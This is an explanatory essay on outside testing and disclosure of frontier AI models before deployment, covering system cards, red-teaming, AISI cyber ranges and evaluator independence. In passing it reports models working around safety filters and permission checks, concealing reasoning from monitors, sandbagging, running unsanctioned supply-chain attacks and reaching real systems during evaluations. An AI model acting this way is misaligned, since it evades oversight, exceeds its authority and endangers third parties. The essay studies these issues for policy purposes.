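# Independent Testing and Public Disclosure of AI Capabilities Before Deployment, and the Lack of Standard Benchmarks

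## How AI models are tested and described before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The developers that train and release these models include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Before a release, the developer tests the model, sometimes invites outsiders to run their own tests, and publishes a document about the results. Many researchers, officials and company heads want outside testing to become routine and the public to learn more from it. They have not agreed on who should do the testing, how much the testers may see or what the developer must publish, and the field has no accepted set of safety tests for all models.

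Most of the vocabulary in these disputes comes from the period between training and release. One recent model shows how that period goes.

### One model, from training to release

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released a language model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards but the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves). This account comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which is more than 200 pages long. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, abilities, limits and safeguards.

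Anthropic first trained the model on public web text, private datasets and text generated by other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant with the values the company wants. It saved copies of the model, called snapshots, during training. It also made a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model's refusal to answer a question about viruses doesn't show how much it knows about them.

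An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do or what someone can make it do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, meant for use on many models. One example is ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must write an attack that uses the flaw. A program checks the attack and awards up to 16 points, for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, with five attempts at each flaw under each of two conditions, for 410 runs in all. In the first condition the model worked until it stopped, and in the second a program prompted it to continue whenever it gave up early. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80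 points in the first condition and 12.61 in the second, and took full control in 222 of the 410 runs.

The same model scored slightly higher on the same tasks when given a simple nudge. Evaluators call the effort to get a model to show its full ability "elicitation". The scaffold is the software around the model during a test, such as its tools, its memory and the rules for retrying.

In red-teaming, which is less scripted, people or other AI models play the attacker and try to get something dangerous out of the model. Anthropic had biologists and chemists develop catastrophic scenarios with a helpful-only version of its model and rate how much it helped, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a web search) to 4 (insight like a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. When ratings differ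 this widely, the result depends heavily on who is on the panel. To test the safeguards, Anthropic had a second AI model attack the first. The attacking model could make up to 400 calls, and it could back up and try another path whenever a safeguard blocked it. Anthropic reported no "critical" jailbreak, meaning a way past the safeguards that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and useful for many kinds of attack.

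A human uplift study is slower still. It compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes starting with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Full expert red-teaming and uplift studies can take several weeks, so AISI reserves them for models with worrying results in the automated tests. It also warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, since they do not mirror how people use a model.

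Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself. Outside testers included METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which had ten business days of access and could see the model's written reasoning. METR ran three tests relevant to whether the model could automate AI research, but it relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed researchers up.

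Developers use a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, to decide whether to release a model. The process typically has two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers. The developer first assesses whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with biological weapons. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

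Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one covers helping people with basic scientific training make known weapons. Anthropic could not say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed it, and applied the safeguards as though it had. It judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold, which a model crosses if it can substitute for the rare experts who could develop new weapons. It also judged that the model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, based mainly on the views of staff rather than on tests. Staff had used the model in their daily work and did not think it was close to replacing them. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests for this threshold because recent models had already exceeded the highest human scores on many of them.

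In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of the successor model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that such threshold judgments are ultimately "a function of vibes" and asked what score would have triggered the higher biological threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions were right but disputes the one on AI research. The question about the score is a good one, because an outsider can hardly check whether a model crossed a threshold if the developer did not state in advance which result would count.

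Anthropic published the system card alongside the release. A separate risk report covers all the company's models and comes out on its own schedule, with redactions in the public version. OpenAI also publishes system cards, and for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, it added a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026). One of the summary's seven points is that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there, which makes the model harder to monitor.

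An audit, which is broader than any of these tests, checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. METR wrote that its work on Mythos 5.1 did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the work was an evaluation, not an audit.

### First, second and third parties

First-party testing is done by the developer, and includes some tests that no one else could run. In Anthropic's CoBench, for example, a model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, which no outsider has, and must find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Second-party testing is done by the developer's contractors, such as the crowd workers whom Anthropic engages through data-work platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Third-party testing is done by an organisation that neither built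 the model nor answers to its developer, as in METR's work on Mythos 5.1.

Contracts can blur the line between a contractor and an independent tester. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its third-party assessors, though some decline, and that no payment depends on the findings. But the contract excerpts it published make the assessor look much like a contractor, because they use the term "Supplier" for the assessor and require OpenAI's written approval before the assessor publishes.

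The Frontier Model Forum gives third-party assessment three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may re-run the developer's tests, review whether they measure the right thing, or check whether the results support the conclusion that release is safe. Re-running catches coding mistakes that a review on paper misses, but it takes a lot of computing and requires a nearly identical model, the original prompts and the scoring rules. OpenAI chose a paper review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company had retrained the model for harm to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. Few outside organisations could repeat an experiment of that size, so OpenAI asked assessors to criticise its methods and results, and changed the final procedure in response.

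To test robustness, the assessor uses its own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. Before GPT-5's release, outside organisations ran their own tests of its autonomy, deception, and skills in biology and hacking. Those assessing biology and hacking tested the model with and without its safeguards.

Outside groups can supplement a developer's testing by providing expertise or extra staff. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, for example, worked with Anthropic on two tests of biological sequence modelling for Mythos 5.1, one of which compared the model with 57 human participants. Helping a developer build a better biology test improves the evidence, but it does not mean the specialist endorses the developer's conclusions.

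The phrase "a third party tested the model" is imprecise. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 included tests that METR chose, but it relied mostly on Anthropic's numbers and did not aim to confirm Anthropic's conclusion. The Forum acknowledges that assessors also design and analyse their tests differently, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. AISI considers the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe.

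### How the calls for outside testing arose

Published descriptions of AI models came before outside testing. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that every trained model come with a short statement of its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. Today's system cards grew out of that idea. By 2023, there were also calls for outside inspection. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith et al., 2023) argued that decisions about these models should not rest on developers' information alone. It reported that 15 companies had signed the White House's voluntary commitments, which call for red-teaming by outsiders. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Neither set of commitments specified how long outsiders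 should have with a model or what they should be able to see.

In September 2026 the heads of rival companies began calling for industry-wide outside testing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed a US-led standards body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body to test advanced models before deployment. In a CBS News interview on September 13, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged competitors to accept outside evaluators (*Anthropic CEO calls for competitors to agree to "third-party evaluators"*, 2026). By September 18 Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had made similar calls. More than 100 people had also signed the AI Evaluator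 Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that welcomes the idea of placing outside evaluators within the companies and sets terms for it. By then some developers also had legal duties under laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

### What "before deployment" means

Some of these calls extend well beyond the weeks before a release. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted outside scrutiny during development and after release, and the AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for evaluators to examine training practices and incidents of real-world harm. The standards body that the companies were discussing would test models "before deployment", but a model keeps changing up to its release and afterward. The experts who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 for biological risk generally worked with an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic considers representative of the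 final one. The difference between the tested and final versions mattered more with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI could not properly test whether the safeguards in the final configuration worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public had only OpenAI's statement that its own outside red-teaming had confirmed that the safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak.

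Users also get more than a set of weights. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request, an older and weaker model answers it instead. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that the same arrangement in the earlier Fable 5 frustrated independent testers, because the model refused some of their test questions or passed them to the weaker model, so they could not fully measure the product. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5. Harvey (2026), in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*, described its return in July with new guardrails and limited access. Anthropic had also revised the Fable 5 system card two days after the model's first release, correcting, among other things, its account of how it had graded one benchmark.

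AISI therefore suggests testing at intervals, whenever the risk may have risen. A developer might give a released model web search or a longer memory for text, or let customers retrain it. Outsiders might build a better scaffold, which can bring out new abilities without changing the model's weights.

Developers also use models internally long before releasing them to the public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newer model helped the company's engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations during prerelease testing. Some hazards also begin during internal use. While staff were using Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic caught it working around safety filters and faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it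 behaves as intended, before staff may use it. The company also applies some controls earlier, during training. After what it calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks, including some for Astra, while it tightened isolation and monitoring.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discusses two models, called Model 1 and Model 2, that the company has no plans to release to the public. A testing requirement tied to public release would not apply to either.

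## The argument for testing by outsiders

The case for bringing in outsiders comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers know more about their models than anyone else does.
2. Developers gain from favourable results.
3. Publishing the results does not cure this, because key details are confidential or need an expert to read them.
4. Competent outsiders can find or confirm what matters.
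5. So outsiders should test frontier models before release.

After vetoing an AI safety bill, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of scholars for advice, and in June 2025 he received *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The report makes a version of this argument without taking a side on any particular law. It finds that the industry discloses little about where its data comes from, how it keeps models safe and secure, how it tests them before deployment and what effects they have afterwards. It recommends requiring companies to publish such information. Drawing on case studies of consumer products and the energy industry, it also argues that regulators should build on companies' expertise but need a way to check their safety claims independently. The report calls this "trust but verify" and recommends legal protection for the outsiders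 who do the verifying.

### What developers know, and what nobody knows

A developer has the training data, the snapshots, the versions without safeguards and the records of its own staff using the model, while an outsider has only what the developer provides, as METR did with Mythos 5.1. The first premise is therefore hard to dispute when it comes to private facts about a model.

A developer's own testing is weaker evidence of what a model can do once other people have it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that users discovered many abilities of earlier models only after release, by finding better prompts or connecting the model to other software. They therefore want outsiders to look for new problems as well as verify the developer's claims. A developer may have missed a problem because it is hard to find, or because the company had reasons not to look.

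Outside testers can verify a developer's claims, which is useful if the developer knows more than it tells. They can also search for new problems, which is useful if the developer knows too little. The argument for outside testing can therefore hold even if the developer discloses everything it knows.

AI companies lack some of the knowledge that testing requires. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) notes that some national security questions involve classified information and that only certain governments can test for them properly. Anderljung and colleagues think companies may also lack expertise on the spread of biological weapons.

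### What developers stand to gain

Tobacco companies had data showing that their products were harmful, but for about fifty years they concealed it and made fraudulent claims about safety. Anderljung and colleagues expect AI developers to face similar incentives when they describe the risks of their own products.

AI developers do sometimes volunteer bad news, though. On September 1, 2026, two days before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had reached "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI had never given a model that rating before, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. A company that always understated its models' risks would have rated Astra lower.

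Still, a high cyber rating can also help a company sell its model. Security professionals want a model that finds flaws, and OpenAI offers approved users more of Astra's cyber abilities through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI therefore has incentives to rate Astra's capabilities high as well as low. It next judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and its incentives all favoured that conclusion. If outsiders could check only one thing, it should be that judgment.

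The argument for outside testing also applies to honest developers. OpenAI says it invites outside assessors partly to protect against blind spots and "self-confirmation". People who design a safeguard tend to test it against the attacks they already had in mind.

In 2024, Anthropic said it was insufficient to leave testing to the decisions of individual private companies, as its own safety policy and those of other developers did. It wanted tests that the public broadly trusts and that apply to every frontier developer. It also admitted that accurate tests that are hard to run would favour companies with more resources. That concern is also behind the charge that big developers ask for rules their smaller rivals can't afford.

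### Why publication alone falls short

If developers know more and have reasons to flatter themselves, making them publish more would help, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that it would not be enough. In their view, companies have good reasons to keep many of the important details confidential, and it takes an expert to interpret them. They also think the public is right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

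Readers can rarely tell from published material exactly how a test was run, whether the result would hold elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. Developers could describe their test conditions in full, but readers still couldn't tell what even the longest system card leaves out. Developers also have to keep some details secret, because a complete record of how a model helped with a pathogen would be most useful to the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

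Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to see the confidential material under secure conditions and publish a conclusion that everyone else can rely on. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, the security of models and user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also cover how the company uses models internally and how it makes decisions about safety, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. A test of one model in isolation could miss all of that. (They also grade audits by level of assurance, and consider the upper levels not yet feasible.)

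The weak point is that the public now has to trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which already assess models for developers, and an auditing requirement would bring such organisations more work. Developers have the same kind of interest in what their system cards say, and such an interest doesn't make either the argument for auditing or the system cards wrong.

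Advocates of outside testing also make a commercial argument, which holds even if every developer is honest. Users, investors and insurers have no reliable way to check that a promised safeguard exists. A hospital that can't tell strong safeguards from weak ones has little reason to pay for the strong ones, and may buy nothing. Credible audits would let such customers buy with confidence, much as audited accounts let people invest in companies they have never visited. Anthropic makes a more defensive version of the argument. It says a major accident would probably bring hasty regulation that is both stifling and ineffective, so the industry is better off having good tests in place first.

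It is unclear how much a lack of audits is holding back AI adoption. Brundage and colleagues say AI systems already inform decisions that affect billions of people every day, and those systems were adopted without audits. The commercial argument is more convincing for medicine, defence and insurance, where the buyer has to answer for a failure. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits in their own purchasing, with the strictest requirements for high-stakes uses, rather than rely on the market to create the demand.

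### A worked case: AISI and the Astra models

The fourth premise, that outsiders can find or confirm what matters, is the easiest to check against experience. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports how GPT-6 Astra and its successor did on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into without human help. The model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps and recover when one fails.

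In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network with a planted way in. A full attack takes 32 steps. AISI reported at the time that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

AISI then built Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The work took five months. AISI ran three OpenAI models on the range:

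| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before.

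Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions, which matter a great deal when interpreting the results. AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, so the test did not show whether the models could avoid detection or do lasting damage on a live network. The test network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

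AISI also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI says they in effect started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The runs therefore show that the models can take over a hardened network from a foothold, but not whether they could have gained that foothold themselves. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

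In OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

The evidence OpenAI described in September concerned finding and exploiting software flaws. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new set of 20 from more recent disclosures. While working on them, Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also defeated a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. AISI instead tested complete attacks on its own range, and concluded that its results support the Critical rating.

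A second outside assessment found a similar improvement but less complete success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate on simulated attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another set of tasks involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the "Easy" tasks, 30% of "Medium", 39% of "Hard" and none of "Elite". Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels may be a poor guide to how difficult the tasks are for an AI model.

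The Zero Energy result is good evidence that outsiders can confirm a developer's claim. It is weaker evidence that they can find what the developer missed or played down, because OpenAI had announced the alarming conclusion three months earlier. AISI also ran the test with safeguards off, so it did not test whether the safeguards were good enough, which the release depended on.

An AISI test of Astra's behaviour is stronger evidence. In announcing the Critical rating, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authority. In one OpenAI test, models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a hard task. Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra never did. On September 28, AISI reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's systems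 depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The rate was 29.2%, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026), and the attacks touched no real systems.

These findings are compatible, because a model can follow an explicit restriction and still do something nobody authorized in a different situation. But someone who had read only OpenAI's September announcement would have formed too favorable an impression.

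The objection that only the companies have the expertise holds for experiments as large as OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, but not for cybersecurity. A government institute working with a security firm and a national agency built a cybersecurity test that only the latest versions of OpenAI's models have beaten. Outsiders have also done well against safeguards. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests.

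Public results from outsiders still need careful reading. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines reported the five hours, although the median run took three times as long. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months people had spent building the range, though building a network is a different task from breaking into one. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concluded, more usefully for the public, that progress in frontier AI changes the risk for all organisations.

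### What a clean result is worth

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI notes that it might have broken into the network with more time, a larger text budget or different prompts. An evaluator can show that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed, but a failed test shows only that this attempt to bring the ability out did not work. AISI called its results for the Astra models "a floor, not a ceiling" for the same reason.

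Standard evaluations cap the computing power an AI agent may use, and AISI found that raising the cap changes how capable the agent appears. In July, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so high scores can be misleading as well as low ones.

A model might also do worse on purpose. Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them, a case that Anderljung and colleagues use to show how a formulaic test encourages gaming. AI evaluators say a model is "sandbagging" if it hides its ability when it detects a test, which could happen even without a dishonest engineer. OpenAI has given some outside assessors access to models' written reasoning to look for signs of sandbagging. This access will help less with Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

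An outside test is therefore more reliable when it finds a danger than when it finds none. The scheme that Anthropic proposed in 2024 accounts for this by testing in two stages. Every frontier model would first go through a fast, broad, automated test, designed to flag too many models rather than too few, and experts would then examine the flagged models. The scheme still depends on a good first test. Anthropic warned that a regime that is easy to run but doesn't measure safety accurately might achieve nothing of substance. It might even do harm if it gave people confidence in a model that nobody had tested rigorously.

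### Why before release?

The first four premises show at most that outside testing is worth having. To conclude that it should happen before release, an advocate also has to hold that some harms come quickly after release or can't be undone, and that preventing them is worth the delay.

This is plainly true of models whose weights anyone can download, because no one can recall the copies. It is less obvious for a model that stays on the company's own servers, where the developer can add restrictions later or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Attackers could still misuse the model before the developer acts. A test just before public release also comes too late to prevent any harm the model does in internal use before then.

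Recent practice has been uneven. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. AISI published its finding about supply-chain attacks 25 days later and the Zero Energy results after almost three months. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in advance, from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published that model's system card on November 17. But the public could not read AISI's findings until December.

The usual objection to outside testing is that it delays release. Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny or red-teaming for frontier models, roughly as long as GPT-4 was evaluated before its release. They note that evaluating new drugs and aircraft can take several years, and that rushed certification contributed to the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Six months is a long delay in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so under a six-month rule the older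 model would still have been in testing when its replacement was ready. Delay also keeps a model from defenders who would use it to find and repair flaws. A developer that waits alone falls behind rivals that don't, which is a good reason for Anthropic's view that the tests should apply to everyone.

Evaluators can do some of the slow work in advance. AISI needed five months to build the Zero Energy range but only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on it. But the Astra models solved the range the first time AISI used it, although AISI had expected it to stay difficult for much longer. A range that every new model solves can't show which model is more dangerous, so evaluators then have to build a new one. Expert red-teaming and uplift studies are harder to prepare in advance.

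Security is a more serious objection than delay. Giving outsiders deep access to a model gives thieves another way to steal it, and a theft can't be reversed. Details of how the developer trained the model can also leak, and may help others build a similar one. Anderljung and colleagues suggest letting evaluators work through a controlled cloud service, so the weights never leave the developer.

Cloud access protects against theft but not against what a model does during a test. In 2026 AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". One of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. On October 1 AISI described the security changes it had made since and the work that remained. In an earlier AISI experiment, an agent confined to an isolated environment worked out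 the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators.

This is a strong argument against careless testing, but it applies to developers too. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which also began with a cyber evaluation, agents compromised another organisation's systems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. Keeping outsiders away would not have made a developer's own tests safe. However, each additional site that runs a dangerous model without safeguards adds risk, which favours using a few well-secured testers for the most hazardous work. Anderljung and colleagues want several independent teams to compete at finding a model's flaws. For cyber and biological weapons, that is hard to reconcile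 with limiting the number of testers.

### How far the comparison with auditors and crash tests holds

Nearly everyone who argues for outside testing compares AI with older industries. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Anthropic names food, medicine, cars and aerospace as sectors with safety standards and testing regimes.

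Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories, under contracts that limit what those people may reveal. This answers the common excuse that outsiders can't see inside an AI company without giving away its secrets. But outside checks can fail. Enron's auditors did not uncover its fraud, which Anderljung and colleagues attribute to the auditors' lack of independence from management, their incentives not to criticise the company, formulaic standards, and an oversight committee with too little expertise and too few resources. A law that only required an outside audit could reproduce all of these faults.

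AI testing has fewer settled standards than financial auditing or crash testing. An accountant checks a company's books against established rules, and a crash-test engineer knows how fast the car should hit the wall. Bommasani and colleagues point out that AI evaluation has no rigorous science behind it yet, so an auditor has little to certify against. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that outside testers should behave more like scientists than auditors, trying to break the model and discover abilities that nobody thought to list.

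AI models also differ from financial accounts and cars as things to test. A set of accounts describes a year that is over, and every car of a given model leaves the factory more or less the same. An AI model keeps changing after release, so an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. They would combine continuous automated monitoring with fresh reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Cars also have a known purpose, while Anthropic calls frontier models "everything machines", and no laboratory can test every use of one.

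Finally, unlike an accountant who reads a company's books, an evaluator who runs a model without its safeguards may put others in danger, as AISI found out. A biology laboratory is a better comparison for that part of the work than an accounting firm. Anderljung and colleagues draw on this comparison when they suggest ranking models by something like biosafety levels, with more demanding scrutiny at each higher level.

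## What makes an evaluator independent

Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron, was a separate company with its own reputation to protect, but it also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), the firm ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

An AI evaluator can likewise be a third party without being independent. What counts as independent now matters because the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, one of the signatories, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. A developer can influence an evaluator in several other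 ways.

### The parts of independence

One way a developer can weaken the independence of testing is by choosing the evaluator. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 9, 2026, about a week after the release of Mythos 5.1, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing. METR had tested Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic could still truthfully say that outsiders had examined it. Anthropic may have had good reasons for declining, but a developer that chooses its own evaluators can avoid the one it expects to be toughest, even if every evaluator it chooses is honest.

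Even a fee that doesn't depend on the findings can compromise an assessor's independence, because an assessor that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many AI assessors are small, so losing a regular client would hurt them badly. They add that research on financial auditing has found that such incentives systematically bias findings toward what management prefers.

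An evaluator may also be free to reach its own conclusions but not to share them. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR describes this work as informal pilots or research collaborations and asks people not to say that it "audited" either model.

Personal ties are harder to see than contracts. Many of the people qualified to assess frontier models come from the companies that build them, and these former employees may still hold shares they cannot yet sell. Other evaluators may hope to work for a company they are assessing, and Koivula and Tlaie compare them to regulators who later join the firms they oversaw.

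Finally, a developer can punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding by suing it, ending its contract or not inviting it back. Fear of this can influence an evaluator even if the developer never threatens it.

In practice, an evaluator can be independent in some ways but not others. AISI is publicly funded, but a developer can decline to give it a model. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but in October 2026 it published a review that Anthropic had the right to veto.

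An evaluator can be independent in all of these respects and still answer too narrow a question. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an article from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

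### The open letter and the AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum letter of September 18, 2026 is the most detailed public attempt to say what independence requires of evaluators who work inside a developer. Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, all signing in a personal capacity. It sets five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control of their work, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and give them no reward that depends on the findings.
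2. Each developer embeds several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, their findings, their access and the terms of the work. They can speak to the company's board without a filter. They can publish findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, which may protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
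4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have some protection from lawsuits, and funding that they can count on even after bad news.
5. Evaluators get the access that a developer's own highly privileged employees have, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The letter is stricter about money than Anthropic's criteria, since it rules out other significant business between a developer and its evaluator. It still lets the developer choose its evaluators and pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Embedding several organisations at once makes letting the developer choose less of a problem, because it would have to find several lenient evaluators.

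The exception for intellectual property is the weakest point. Almost anything about how a company builds its models could count as intellectual property, and the letter does not say who decides whether an interest is "critical".

The letter says conditions like these should be standardised and enforceable, and it cites AEF-1, a written set of terms for outside evaluations, as an example. AEF-1 standardises the arrangement between an evaluator and a developer, but two evaluators could follow it and run entirely different tests. The letter lists three early adopters: the research organisation Transluce, for an evaluation concerning mental health; the biosecurity group SecureBio, in its working principles; and METR, in a risk report from May 2026.

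All three are evaluators, and staff from each signed the letter. An evaluator can insist on good terms only if it is willing to turn down work, and a small organisation that can't do its job without access may not be. METR adopted AEF-1 for the May report, yet accepted Anthropic's veto over the review it published months later, in October. The letter says that far more work is needed.

### The dispute over publication

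In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". In negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the discussions.

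The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Both measures have drawbacks. Employees will speak less frankly to an evaluator if a colleague is watching. A ban on working at two companies would make the companies harder to compare. If the ban covered whole organisations, each evaluator would depend more heavily on a single developer.

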